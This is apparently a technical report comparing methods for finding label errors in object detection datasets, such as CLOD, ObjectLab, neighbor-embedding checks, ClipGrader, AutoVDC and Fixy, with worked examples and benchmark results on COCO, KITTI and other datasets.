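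The CLOD results fit this account. For all corruptions except deletions, CLOD found nearly 80 percent of the corrupted boxes at a false positive rate below 10 percent. Finding the same share of deletions raised the false positive rate to about 30 percent. If 1 percent of the candidates were real errors, precision would be about 7 percent at the first setting and less than 3 percent at the second.

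Undetected objects cause a similar problem for insertions. If the detector misses a small or blurred pedestrian, a correct box around that pedestrian scores 0.04, the same as the box on empty asphalt. The loss check has the same weakness.

The pile-up at 0.04 also affects the choice of threshold. Chachuła and colleagues suggest reviewing the COCO boxes that score below 0.039, a total of 25,144, or 2.8 percent of all boxes. They chose that value because the number of boxes rises sharply above it. The rise probably occurs because the formula gives every lone box without a prediction a score of 0.04 when α is 0.8. At that setting, the cut-off excludes all of these boxes from review, including any inserted on empty background. A box scores below the cut-off only when at least three columns disagree, for example when the label is "bus" and the detector predicts both a car and a van with high confidence.

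### Shifted boxes and crowded scenes

CLOD uses box coordinates only to form clusters. Once a given box and a prediction are in the same cluster, their IoU does not affect the score, so a shifted box with an IoU of 0.55 gets the same score as a perfect one.

If the detector predicts the cyclist's true position exactly, a given box shifted sideways by a quarter of its width still has an IoU of 0.6 with the prediction and stays in its cluster. A shift of half the width lowers the IoU to 0.33. CLOD then makes two clusters, one with only the given box and one with only the prediction, so one shifted box looks like an insertion and a deletion. Chachuła and colleagues found that CLOD did no better than guessing on small shifts and changes of scale. When they disturbed each box by 50 percent of its dimensions, CLOD found these errors about as often as it found other errors.

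Raising the IoU limit would catch smaller shifts, but it would also separate correct boxes from slightly loose predictions. On COCO, Chachuła and colleagues got their best results with limits of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

Single linkage can also hide errors in a crowd. If two pedestrians overlap with an IoU above 0.5, their boxes and predictions end up in one cluster. Deleting one pedestrian's box would still leave the "person" column with a label of 1 and a high confidence. A duplicate "person" box drawn over a real pedestrian is also hidden, because it joins the existing cluster and gets that cluster's good score.

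Scoring is fast once the predictions exist. CLOD took about 17 minutes to score the 3.94 million predictions on COCO, so training the auditing detector takes up almost all of the time needed for the check.

### How ObjectLab scores an image

ObjectLab applies a separate rule to each of three errors instead of forming clusters. Tkachenko and colleagues call these errors overlooked, badly located and swapped, which correspond to deleted, shifted and relabeled boxes in this report.

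All three rules depend on how similar two boxes are. Tkachenko and colleagues define the similarity as 0.9 times the IoU plus 0.1 times a distance term, exp(−*d*/0.1), which shrinks as the distance *d* grows. Here *d* is the straight-line distance between the two boxes' sets of four corner coordinates, expressed as fractions of the image's size. For the earlier example of a car whose predicted box sits 20 pixels too far to the right, in an image 1,000 pixels wide, the IoU is 0.67, the distance term is 0.75 and the similarity is 0.68. The distance term breaks ties between pairs of boxes that don't overlap, which would otherwise all have a similarity of 0.

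To find **badly located** boxes, ObjectLab compares each given box with overlapping predictions of the same class that have a confidence above 0.5. The box's score is its similarity to the closest prediction. If there is none, the score is 1, the best possible. Tkachenko and colleagues justify this default by observing that a well-trained detector usually either misses an object completely or draws a good box around it.

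ObjectLab's **swapped** score compares each given box with predictions of other classes that have a confidence above 0.95. The score is 1 minus the similarity to the closest such prediction, or 1 if there are none. If the detector predicts "car" with a confidence of 0.97 in almost the same place as a box labeled "bus", and their similarity is 0.95, the box scores 0.05. If the confidence were 0.90, the prediction would not count, and the score would not reflect the wrong class.

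The **overlooked** rule scores predictions, because a deleted box can't be scored. It again uses only predictions with confidence above 0.95. A prediction far from any given box of its class gets a score close to 0. If the image has no given box of that class, the score is the lowest similarity in the dataset multiplied by 1 minus the confidence, so a prediction with confidence 0.99 counts as stronger evidence of a missing box than one with confidence 0.98.

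ObjectLab's confidence threshold of 0.95 filters out the many weak predictions that cause problems for CLOD. In one COCO image, a detector mistook a hairbrush for a zebra with moderate confidence. Ranking images by mAP would have placed this correctly labeled image among the worst, with a score of 0, but ObjectLab gave it a score of 1. However, the threshold also makes ObjectLab miss a deleted or relabeled box unless the detector is almost certain about the object.

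### From box scores to an image score

ObjectLab combines the box scores for each error with *softmin pooling*, a weighted average that gives low scores more weight. Each box's weight is proportional to exp(1 − *q*), where *q* is its score. The minimum would depend only on the worst box, and an ordinary mean would be too sensitive to small variations among correct boxes.

Suppose three boxes in the street scene have a swapped score of 1 and the relabeled car has a swapped score of 0.05. The mean is 0.76, the minimum is 0.05 and the softmin is 0.56. The image's final score is the geometric mean of the three pooled scores, which is the cube root of their product. If the pooled swapped score is the softmin, 0.56, and the other two pooled scores are 1, the final score is 0.82.

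With this formula, one wrong box has less effect in a crowded image. If the relabeled car is among 19 correct boxes, the softmin rises to 0.89 and the final score to 0.96. A correctly labeled image with slightly loose boxes could easily score the same. In the software version, lowering the temperature setting can bring the softmin closer to the minimum, so the correct boxes dilute the effect of the wrong one less. The score is approximately independent of the number of boxes only at a low temperature, although Cleanlab's tutorial states that the number doesn't affect it.

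### The published rule and the software

Northcutt and colleagues released confident learning as an open-source package called cleanlab, which now also contains ObjectLab. ObjectLab's code differs from its published pseudocode, most importantly in the rule for overlooked boxes.

In the pseudocode, ObjectLab compares a confident prediction only with given boxes of the same class that do not overlap it. In an image of a single car with a correct box and a prediction at 0.98 confidence, the given box overlaps the prediction, so the rule excludes it. No other "car" box remains, and the prediction gets a score near 0, as if someone had deleted the car's box. A literal implementation would flag almost every correctly labeled image with only one object of a class.

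Cleanlab's published code avoids this by skipping any prediction that overlaps any of the given boxes, whatever its class and however small the overlap. The lone car no longer causes a false flag, but a deleted box now goes unnoticed if the object's predicted box overlaps a neighbor's box. In the street scene, the cyclist is behind the pedestrian. If their boxes overlap by even a few pixels, ObjectLab skips the prediction for the pedestrian, and deleting the pedestrian's box does not lower the overlooked score. A large box, such as one around a bus or a dining table, hides deletions across its whole area.

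The code and the paper differ in two smaller ways in how they compute the similarity. The code measures distance between the centers of the boxes rather than their corners. It also uses α to weight the IoU, while the paper uses α to weight the distance. Setting α to the paper's value of 0.1 in the code therefore gives a similarity that depends mostly on distance.

The package can also flag images instead of ranking them. Cleanlab's code computes the detector's average precision on each class and derives a threshold from it. It treats a box as an error if its score is at or below the threshold for its class, and flags any image with at least one error. Classes that the detector handles well get higher thresholds, so its disagreements with the labels are more likely to be flagged there. However, the code measures average precision against the given labels, which may be wrong. Heavy corruption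 of one class would lower that class's average precision and therefore its threshold, making the check more lenient when it should be strict.

### Why an inserted box passes

Consider how these rules treat the "person" box on empty asphalt, assuming that the detector correctly predicts nothing there.

- The badly located rule looks for an overlapping "person" prediction, finds none and returns 1.
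- The swapped rule looks for a confident prediction of another class. If the image has none, it returns 1. If the nearest is a car half the image's width away, the similarity is below 0.0001 and the score is still above 0.999.
- The overlooked rule scores predictions, and the inserted box adds no prediction.

The inserted box therefore gets a near-perfect score, which can even make the image look cleaner when the scores are pooled. In the scene with the relabeled car, inserting one box on the asphalt raises the swapped score from 0.56 to 0.63.

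Tkachenko and colleagues left this case out because they found no superfluous boxes. Their choice also keeps correct boxes from being flagged when the detector misses an object. In one COCO image, the detector missed a correctly labeled sports ball. ObjectLab gave the image a score of 1, while ranking by mAP gave it a 0. If annotators almost never label objects that aren't there, most given boxes without a matching prediction will be like the ball, and ignoring them saves reviewers a lot of work.

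ObjectLab can still catch some insertions near real objects through two rules, though neither helps with a box inserted on empty road. It gives a low swapped score to a "bus" box drawn over a confidently predicted car. It also penalizes nearly identical given boxes with different classes, unless the user switches that option off.

FiftyOne, Voxel51's tool for managing image datasets, handles unmatched boxes differently. According to Voxel51's *fiftyone.brain* documentation, the *mistakenness* function pairs given boxes with predictions and gives each matched box one score for the chance that its class is wrong and another for the chance that its position is wrong. The function marks a prediction as "possible missing" if it is likely correct but has no matching given box, and marks a given box as "possible spurious" if it is likely incorrect and has no matching prediction. This covers all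 four corruptions, but deletions and insertions get a yes-or-no mark instead of a score that a reviewer could use to rank them.

FiftyOne uses whatever predictions the user supplies, so the user has to make sure they are held out. The results also depend on the detector. In Voxel51's *Finding Detection Mistakes with FiftyOne*, a tutorial on a sample of COCO images, the older detector Faster R-CNN helped to find an unlabeled apple. A newer one, EfficientDet D7, gave much better results and easily found a snowboard labeled "skis". The scores for position were less dependable. Some high scores went to boxes around people on a beach, which were small and overlapping but not clearly wrong.

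### Each team's test of the other's method

Chachuła and colleagues compared CLOD with ObjectLab on injected errors, using COCO and images from Waymo, a driving dataset. They scored individual boxes and chose the best parameters for both methods by trying many combinations. These are their AUROC values:

| Corruption | CLOD, COCO | ObjectLab, COCO | CLOD, Waymo | ObjectLab, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
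| Deleted | 0.710 | 0.524 | 0.705 | 0.564 |
| Inserted | 0.897 | not covered | 0.967 | not covered |
| Relabeled | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.854 |
| Shifted (moved) | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Shifted (resized) | 0.850 | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.828 |

CLOD is clearly better at finding deleted boxes, where ObjectLab is close to guessing. ObjectLab's strict confidence threshold probably contributes, since it can't flag a missing box if the detector's prediction for that box falls below the threshold. Its rule about overlapping boxes may contribute too, if the version tested had it. ObjectLab is better at finding relabeled boxes, especially on Waymo, and the two are about equally good at finding shifted boxes. Chachuła and colleagues recommend ObjectLab for small, uniform datasets with few classes.

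The figures for CLOD probably overstate its performance somewhat. The inserted boxes had random sizes and classes, so many must have looked absurd, unlike the copied boxes that Schubert and colleagues inserted. In their separate test of CLOD alone, Chachuła and colleagues trained the detectors on the original training labels and corrupted a fifth of the validation data. The detectors had therefore never learned from an injected error, an advantage that the owner of a suspect dataset doesn't have.

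Tkachenko and colleagues ran their own comparison, and ObjectLab won it. They used 5,000 computer-generated street images from a dataset called SYNTHIA-AL and corrupted some of the labels, so that 22 percent of the images had at least one deleted, relabeled or shifted box. Each method then ranked whole images:

| Detector | Average precision, ObjectLab | Average precision, CLOD | Errors in top 100, ObjectLab | Errors in top 100, CLOD |
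|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron-X101 | 0.502 | 0.25 | 89 | 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.23 | 88 | 11 |

A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.22 and put about 22 mislabeled images in the top 100. CLOD's average precision was barely higher than that, and its top 100 contained fewer mislabeled images than a random ranking's would. ObjectLab also had higher average precision than CLOD on natural errors in COCO, but only slightly (0.273 versus 0.26 with Faster R-CNN).

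These results do not contradict the AUROC values, because Tkachenko and colleagues had to convert CLOD's cluster scores into image scores and used the mean, which works poorly for CLOD. Every unmatched prediction scores below 0.2, so a few false predictions can move a perfectly labeled image to the top of the list, while one wrong box among many correct ones barely changes the mean. Their corrupted images also contained no inserted boxes, the errors that CLOD finds best and ObjectLab does not check for.

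## Label checks with pretrained models

A model trained on other data, unlike a held-out copy of the detector, cannot have learned errors that recur throughout the suspect dataset.

The simplest way to use such a model is to run a pretrained detector on the images, take the predictions that match no given box, and rank them by confidence. When Penquitt and colleagues (2026) did this with Grounding DINO, the best F1 was 59.3 percent on KITTI and 43.5 percent on COCO. ObjectLab reached 36.9 and 30.8 percent with the same detector. Ranking unmatched predictions suits these datasets because most of their errors are missing boxes. Like ObjectLab, this method would miss a box inserted on empty road.

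### Comparing each box with similar-looking boxes

Boxes around similar-looking objects should mostly have the same class. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, used this idea to check image classification datasets with a method called SimiFeat. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, adapted it to boxes:

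1. Crop every given box out of its image.
2. Use a pretrained network to turn each crop into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They tried five networks: the older ResNet-34, two sizes of CLIP (which learned from images and their captions), DINO and DINOv2.
3. For each crop, find the 10 crops with the most similar embeddings and count the classes of their boxes.
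4. Score the box by how well its own class agrees with those counts.
5. Estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, and flag that many of the lowest-scoring boxes.

The score is the share of neighbors that have the box's class, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared shares of all classes. Suppose the car relabeled "bus" has nine neighbors labeled "car" and one labeled "bus". Its score is 0.1/√0.82, or 0.11, compared with 0.99 if it had the correct label.

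Dividing by the square root helps when the neighbors disagree. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a wrong label matches 40 percent of its neighbors, and the other 60 percent have the correct class. A correct label elsewhere matches only 34 percent of its neighbors, and the rest are split evenly between two other classes. The correct label looks more suspicious by share alone. After the division, the wrong label scores 0.55 and the correct one 0.59, so the wrong label ranks as more suspicious.

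The threshold in step 5 comes from an estimator described in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021). It assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbors truly belong to the same class, so disagreement among their labels indicates how often labels are wrong. The estimator uses this disagreement to estimate how common each true class is and how often each class is labeled correctly. Bayes' rule then gives the share of each label's uses that are correct. If 5 percent of boxes really contain buses, 90 percent of those are labeled "bus", and 6 percent of all boxes are labeled "bus", then 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.06 = 75 percent of the "bus" labels are correct. The check therefore flags the lowest-scoring quarter of the boxes labeled "bus".

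The method is fast because it requires no training on the suspect boxes. Checking about 43,000 boxes from Pascal VOC took 5 to 16 minutes, depending on the network.

However, the method cannot find deleted boxes, because they leave nothing to crop. Inserted boxes can be cropped, but there is no "background" class to compare them with, so a crop of empty asphalt gets a low score only if its neighbors happen to have other classes. Sieberichs and colleagues did not inject errors of this kind.

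### Random, uniform and positional errors

Researchers injected wrong classes and shifted boxes into a cleaned version of Pascal VOC. When they gave 40 percent of the boxes a random wrong class, F1 was about 0.95 with CLIP and DINO embeddings. When they instead gave each altered box the next class in a fixed list, F1 rose until 10 percent of the boxes were wrong, then fell and settled near 0.6.

The neighbors' labels partly explain the decline. Suppose 40 percent of all cars get a random wrong class out of 19. Of a mislabeled car's ten neighbors, about six are then labeled "car" and four have various other classes, so the car's own wrong class is rare among them. If all the altered cars become "bus" instead, about four of the ten neighbors are labeled "bus". By chance, "bus" will have an outright majority for roughly one mislabeled car in six, and the wrong label will look correct. Sieberichs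 and colleagues saw a similar decline on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to identical errors in the same neighborhood.

They blame the threshold for the check's false flags on Pascal VOC. Nearly half the boxes contain people, and at a 40 percent error rate, about 7,700 of those boxes are mislabeled as the next class in the list, "potted plant". These outnumber the few real potted plant boxes. The estimator wrongly gave both classes similar error rates, so the check flagged many people whose labels were correct.

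The share of wrong labels among a box's neighbors can be high even when the share in the whole dataset is tiny. If every van of one make and model were labeled "car", the ten nearest neighbors of each would be other such vans, and the wrong label would get a perfect score of 1. An attacker could arrange this by relabeling only objects that look alike. A clean embedding doesn't help, because the labels being compared still come from the suspect dataset.

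Shifted boxes were much harder to find than wrong classes. Many went unflagged even when 40 percent of the boxes had an IoU of only 0.4 with the original. ResNet-34 was the weakest at finding wrong classes but did well on shifted boxes, where DINOv2 was the worst. This is probably because a network that is good at recognizing a cyclist gives similar embeddings to a whole cyclist and to most of one.

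### False alarms and the KITTI review

The check also flags many correct boxes. On the cleaned Pascal VOC data, before any errors were injected, the five networks flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 of the 43,294 boxes. Sieberichs and colleagues reviewed all the flags and found only 63 real errors. Most false flags were on objects partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

DINOv2 flagged the fewest boxes. If 1 percent of the boxes had a wrong class and its false flags stayed the same, its precision would be at most about 20 percent, even if it caught every error.

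They also reviewed every flag on KITTI, whose errors are natural. Together the five networks led them to 1,722 faulty boxes out of 51,853. Of these, 1,195 had a wrong class and 197 a bad position. Many of the other 330 had no visible object inside, often because something completely hid the object. The best single network, the smaller version of CLIP, found only 655 of the wrong classes, so the networks caught partly different errors.

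These totals depend heavily on KITTI's "Don't Care" label, which marks regions with unlabeled or ambiguous objects. If such a region contained a recognizable car, the reviewers could count it as a wrong class. Only about 100 of the 1,195 wrong classes were on boxes with other labels. Outside "Don't Care", the smaller CLIP network raised 2,113 flags, of which 66 were wrong classes and 273 were other faults, so about five flags in six were false. Recall is unknown because the reviewers checked only boxes that at least one network had flagged.

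The method also fails if the embedding doesn't separate the dataset's classes. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) reports poor results with SimiFeat on images of ostracods, tiny crustaceans. Guessing an image's class from its nearest neighbors was never more than about 31 percent accurate, no better than always guessing the most common species. Similar classes in a street dataset, such as vans and cars, could cause the same problem to a lesser degree, since they are easier to tell apart than ostracod species.

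### ClipGrader

Checking a box's position requires a model that is sensitive to where the box's edges are. *ClipGrader* (Lu, Bian and Shah, 2025) fine-tunes CLIP for this purpose. It draws one box in magenta on the image and crops a square around it, with sides 1.2 to 1.5 times the size of the box. CLIP then compares the crop with two sentences per class, one for a good box and one for a bad box, and with one sentence for a box around background. For COCO's 80 classes, that makes 161 sentences.

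Lu and colleagues used COCO's own boxes as good training examples. For bad examples, they altered those boxes until their IoU with the originals was between 0.5 and 0.8. For background examples, they placed random boxes that had little or no overlap with labeled objects.

On COCO's validation images, ClipGrader chose the correct sentence 91 percent of the time. At one threshold it accepted only 1.8 percent of the bad boxes, but it also rejected 15.3 percent of the good ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 10,000 boxes with 100 bad ones, it would flag about 98 bad boxes and 1,500 good ones.

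ClipGrader must be trained on boxes that are mostly correct, so the owner of a suspect dataset would need a trusted portion. A small portion may be enough, since accuracy was still 87 percent with a tenth of COCO's training data and 77 percent with a hundredth. But the trusted boxes need to cover every class. When Lu and colleagues tested the COCO version on more than 1,100 classes that were not in its training data, accuracy fell to about 11 percent, and it classified many of the unfamiliar objects as background. Like the neighbor check, ClipGrader cannot find deleted boxes, because it only grades existing boxes.

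### AutoVDC and vision-language judges

Vision-language models can answer questions about images, so a program can use one to check whether a label is right. *VDC* (2023) took this approach. Sieberichs and colleagues point out that it needs large models and a hand-made catalog of questions. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of questions by first using an ordinary detector to find disputed boxes.

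AutoVDC matches the detector's predictions to the given boxes at an IoU of 0.65. It flags a disagreement when the classes differ, a given box has no matching prediction, or a confident prediction has no matching box. For each disagreement, it draws the box on a crop of the image and prompts the vision-language model to judge whether the box contains the named object and, if so, whether it fits well enough. When there is no given box, AutoVDC draws the predicted one, which allows it to find deleted boxes.

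To test this on KITTI, Vasa and colleagues removed ambiguous regions and heavily occluded objects, then corrupted about 30 percent of the labels, split evenly among the four types of corruption. The detector flagged 96 percent of the errors. The table gives the share of these flagged errors that each vision-language model recognized.

| Model | Shifted | Relabeled | Deleted | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
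| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1% | 57% | 99% | 80% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| ViP-LLaVA | 58% | 66% | 41% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 85% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama, fine-tuned with written reasons | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

Without fine-tuning, the best models were good at recognizing wrong classes and inserted boxes but missed at least a third of the shifted boxes. DeepSeek-VL2 caught almost every deletion but almost no shifts. A model that checks whether the object is present but not how well the box fits would produce this pattern. It would catch a deletion by confirming that the detector's box contains a pedestrian, but it would also accept a shifted box that still contains most of the cyclist.

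Fine-tuning Llama raised the whole system's F1 from 0.60 to 0.93, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4.1. The test favored the fine-tuned models because they had trained on other KITTI images with the same four kinds of injected error. The detector had also trained on KITTI's original labels, without injected errors.

Vasa and colleagues trained a more realistic detector on nuImages, a larger driving dataset, with about 15 percent of the labels corrupted. It flagged 86 percent of the errors in the test set, but only 19 percent of its flags were real errors. Adding Llama, fine-tuned with written reasons, raised the precision to 78 percent, and the whole system found 77 percent of the errors. With Llama not fine-tuned, the precision was 30 percent and the system found 44 percent of the errors.

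The detector is supposed to save work by sending only a few boxes to the vision-language model. Its precision of 19 percent and recall of 86 percent in this test imply that it flagged roughly two thirds of all labels, so it saved little work. The fine-tuned Llama also had an advantage, because it learned from nuImages labels that were clean until researchers corrupted half of them.

The fine-tuned system also found some natural errors. On KITTI test images with no injected errors, it flagged 71 boxes, and 39 of them were wrong. Most of the wrong boxes were around objects completely hidden behind something else.

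AutoVDC is poor at catching repeated errors. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may learn a consistent error and then fail to flag it. The vision-language model would never receive those boxes, even if it could have recognized the error. Sending it every annotated box would fix this for relabeled and inserted boxes but would require more model calls. It would not help with deleted boxes, because the program can only locate a missing box if the detector predicts one.

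Current models are much more capable than GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash 2.0, so they may need less fine-tuning to judge box positions. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown by corruption type for models released in 2026. *MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026) used the newer Gemini 3 Pro to judge 200 boxes from each of its source datasets, with people checking 20 from each. The aim was to measure data quality, so the results don't include the share of known errors that Gemini caught. The instructions also counted a box as correct if the object was mostly inside it, which would let many oversized boxes pass.

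### Training a network on artificial errors

Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) developed a check in which a network detects label errors as if they were objects. The network receives the photograph, a drawing of the given boxes colored by class, a similar drawing of a pretrained detector's predictions, and usually a third drawing that shows where the first two differ. It outputs boxes around likely errors.

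The training data comes from a dataset that the researchers assume is correct. A program alters each box with a probability of, for example, 20 percent. It chooses at random whether to delete the box, change its class or insert a random extra box. Because the program made the errors, the researchers know where they all are. Repeating this ten times on Pascal VOC gave about 94,000 errors to learn from.

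On new images with the same kind of errors, the network reached an F1 of 56.7 percent on VOC and 61.2 percent on COCO. It outperformed the simple baseline that had beaten the loss check on the same data.

The network seems to learn mainly how to compare labels with predictions. In a test on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes whose labels outline objects pixel by pixel, removing the photograph from the input improved F1 from 56.7 to 57.6 percent. A network that relies this much on the pretrained detector will repeat some of the detector's mistakes.

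The method performs worse on natural errors than on injected ones. On Cityscapes, recall fell from 96 percent on injected errors to 70 percent on natural ones, and precision fell from 40 to 7 percent. Precision was bound to fall because natural errors are rarer, but rarity doesn't explain the lower recall. The 70 percent may be too high, since the researchers identified natural errors by reviewing the flags of this method and one other. For boxes, they reviewed the flags on 200 random images each from COCO and VOC. They found that 35 of 85 flags in COCO and 13 of 70 in VOC were real errors.

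The training errors did not include shifted boxes, so the network had no examples of them to learn from. The inserted boxes were random, as in the tests of CLOD, so they were probably easier to spot than a car-sized box that an attacker places on a road. The experiments also had no errors that followed a rule, such as always changing one class to another in certain scenes. Owners could add such errors to the training data, but only if they guessed the rule.

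### Comparing video frames and sensors

Driving datasets often contain video and measurements from LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser pulses to measure distances. Both provide more evidence about an object than a single photograph. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents Fixy, a check that uses video and LiDAR to find missing labels, which in this case are three-dimensional boxes.

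Fixy links a LiDAR detector's predictions to human labels that overlap them, and links boxes in neighboring frames into tracks. It then discards every track that contains a human label, which leaves tracks that only the detector found. To separate real objects from false predictions, it learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each class. A truck that keeps about the same volume and moves at a plausible speed scores higher than a track whose volume jumps from frame to frame.

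Human annotators had missed 24 objects in a 15-second scene that Kang and colleagues checked exhaustively. Fixy's top 10 flags for each class included 18 of them. In the study, Fixy found a motorcycle that appeared for less than a second and that an earlier audit had missed. On a public dataset from Lyft, 69 percent of Fixy's top 10 flags were real errors, compared with 32 to 39 percent for hand-written consistency rules.

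Fixy can only find a missing object if the LiDAR detector predicts it. It also depends partly on existing labels, because they supply the normal sizes and speeds and may have been used to train the detector. Kang and colleagues attribute Fixy's weaker results on the Lyft data partly to a detector trained on noisy labels.

Kang and colleagues found that annotators who missed an object in their two datasets had usually missed it in every frame. They found only one gap in an otherwise labeled track, the kind of error that is easy to spot. According to *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020), people also tend to repeat a mistake in consecutive frames, and tracking software can carry a wrong box forward. Such a box moves as smoothly as a correct one, so checking for sudden jumps would not reveal it.

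Comparing sensors avoids that problem, because a person still reflects laser pulses after someone deletes their box. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) mention one check for LiDAR data, LidarMetaDetect, which looks for predictions that have no matching box but that a second model rates as probably correct.

One sensor often misses a correctly labeled object that another detects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 labeled objects in three driving datasets. It found that 16.8 percent of the traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9 percent of the trucks. A check that flagged every box without a LiDAR detection would therefore wrongly flag about one in six correctly labeled cones.

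## Randomly injected errors and natural errors compared

Injected errors are convenient for testing because researchers know where each one is. Researchers have to find natural errors by hand before they can calculate a check's recall. Studies that did this suggest that a good score on injected errors only weakly predicts performance on natural ones. Label checks find natural errors, sometimes hundreds, but they also flag many correct labels and fail to catch a large share of missing boxes, the most common kind of natural error.

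### The 200 most suspicious flags in real datasets

On injected errors in BDD100k, the loss check had an AUROC above 0.92. Schubert and colleagues then ran it on the original labels of four public datasets and reviewed the 200 flags with the highest loss in each. They applied each dataset's labeling rules and counted any flag they were unsure about as a false positive. One flag can cover several errors, so precision here is the share of flags with at least one error.

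| Dataset | Precision | Missing boxes | Superfluous boxes | Wrong classes | Bad positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 15.5% | 2 | 3 | 26 | 3 |
| KITTI | 47.5% | 0 | 75 | 4 | 17 |
| COCO | 24.5% | 1 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.5% | 0 | 13 | 10 | 0 |

The 800 flags included only three missing boxes, although Schubert and colleagues noticed that missing boxes were the most common error in COCO and VOC. Correct boxes on unrecognized objects took up much of the top of the candidate lists for those two datasets, and checking further down was impractical because VOC alone had about 265,000 candidates.

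KITTI's precision looks much better than the other datasets', but its images come from video, so one box left on a hidden car for ten frames can count as ten superfluous boxes. The 75 in the table may come from far fewer separate mistakes.

Schubert and colleagues then searched only for missing boxes. They kept a candidate only if its IoU with every given box, regardless of class, was below 0.3. This removed the hard but correct boxes, because each of those lies on a given box. Precision among the new top 200 rose to 61.0 percent on COCO and 71.5 percent on VOC, where 143 correct flags covered 175 missing boxes.

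With the same filter, precision was 97.0 percent on a company's dataset of car photographs. Each image shows one car, with boxes around parts such as wheels, doors and mirrors. A missing mirror box is probably easy to notice when almost every other car has one.

The filter worked because the researchers already knew which error to look for. It also discards candidates on inserted, relabeled or slightly shifted boxes. A dataset owner who tunes a check this way to honest annotators' usual mistakes stops looking for most of what an attacker might do.

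### ObjectLab on artificial and natural errors

On SYNTHIA, where 22 percent of images had an injected error, 89 of ObjectLab's top 100 images were mislabeled. To test it on natural errors, Tkachenko and colleagues used 2,171 COCO images that two other groups had re-annotated for five classes: person, chair, cup, car and traffic light. An image counted as mislabeled if both new annotations disagreed with COCO's but agreed with each other, and as correct if all three agreed. Two annotations agreed if the mAP between them was high enough. Tkachenko and colleagues inspected the remaining images by hand, bringing the total to 251 mislabeled images, or 11.6 percent.

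On this set, ObjectLab's top 100 contained 49 mislabeled images with the same detector and 43 with Faster R-CNN. Much of the drop from 89 to 49 comes from the design of the two sets. A random top 100 would have contained about 22 mislabeled images in SYNTHIA and 12 in the COCO set, so ObjectLab did roughly four times better than chance on both. SYNTHIA also had more mislabeled images to find, about 1,100 compared with 251.

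A fairer way to compare the datasets is to flag as many images in each as are mislabeled, which makes precision and recall equal. Both were 0.44 on SYNTHIA and 0.34 on the COCO images. These figures imply that ObjectLab wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the correctly labeled images in SYNTHIA and 9 percent in COCO. It found a smaller share of the natural errors in COCO but also wrongly flagged a smaller share of the correctly labeled images, so neither result is clearly better.

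However, the COCO set may be missing the hardest natural errors. Overlooking one person in the back of a crowd barely changes an image's mAP, so three annotations could count as agreeing even if one of them lacks that person's box. After looking through ObjectLab's rankings, Tkachenko and colleagues estimated that about 5 percent of COCO images had a missing box. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 5,000 COCO images and counted 16,219 missing boxes, more than three per image on average.

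### Re-annotating the pedestrians in KITTI

Measuring recall on natural errors requires a nearly complete list of those errors. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) compiled one for pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. Their framework, REC✓D, sends suspected errors flagged by a label check to crowd workers, who each answer one short question at a time.

The researchers collected boxes in two ways to build the reference labels. In one, three annotators drew boxes around every person who did not have one yet. In the other, annotators marked people with points and then drew boxes around the marked people. The researchers merged the results and removed duplicates by hand.

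Eleven people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what that human was doing, since KITTI has separate classes for cyclists and seated people. Multiplying the share who saw a real human by the share who said the person was standing or walking gives a probability that the box contains a pedestrian. If the shares are 10 of 11 and 9 of 11, the probability is 0.91 × 0.82, or about 0.74. Disputed boxes got more answers. When experts audited 200 of the images, they found only two pedestrians that the new labels might have missed, about 0.5 percent.

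The number of errors in KITTI depends on which pedestrians should have had a box. The table leaves out the "Don't Care" regions and again counts an overlapping box as misaligned if its IoU is below 0.5.

| Minimum height | Missing, probability at least 0.5 | Missing, at least 0.8 | Misaligned, at least 0.5 | Misaligned, at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 341 | 121 | 173 | 112 |
| 25 pixels | 228 | 97 | 156 | 109 |
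| 40 pixels | 91 | 42 | 114 | 87 |

KITTI had 384 errors by the researchers' default standard (25 pixels and a probability of 0.5). Their strict count was 206, and their loosest, which included the "Don't Care" regions, was 862. The share of pedestrians without a well-fitting box was therefore between a fifth and a half.

Only 42 of the 341 missing pedestrians in the first row were easy to see, meaning they were at least 40 pixels tall and clearly pedestrians to most annotators. Some of the errors counted as misaligned boxes may be missing boxes, because an overlooked person standing next to a labeled one overlaps that neighbor's box. The comparison also showed that 85 original boxes did not contain a pedestrian.

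### What the detectors never predicted

To test recall, Penquitt and colleagues (2025) used people at least 25 pixels tall with a probability above 0.8, this time including "Don't Care" regions. The original labels had no well-fitting box for 330 of these people. Boxes were missing for 218 and misaligned for 112.

They ran two detectors trained on other KITTI images, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN. Even at the lowest confidence threshold, YOLOX's predictions covered only 186 of the 330 and Cascade R-CNN's covered 260, leaving 44 and 21 percent undetected. When the test also included smaller figures and more doubtful cases, up to 66 percent went undetected.

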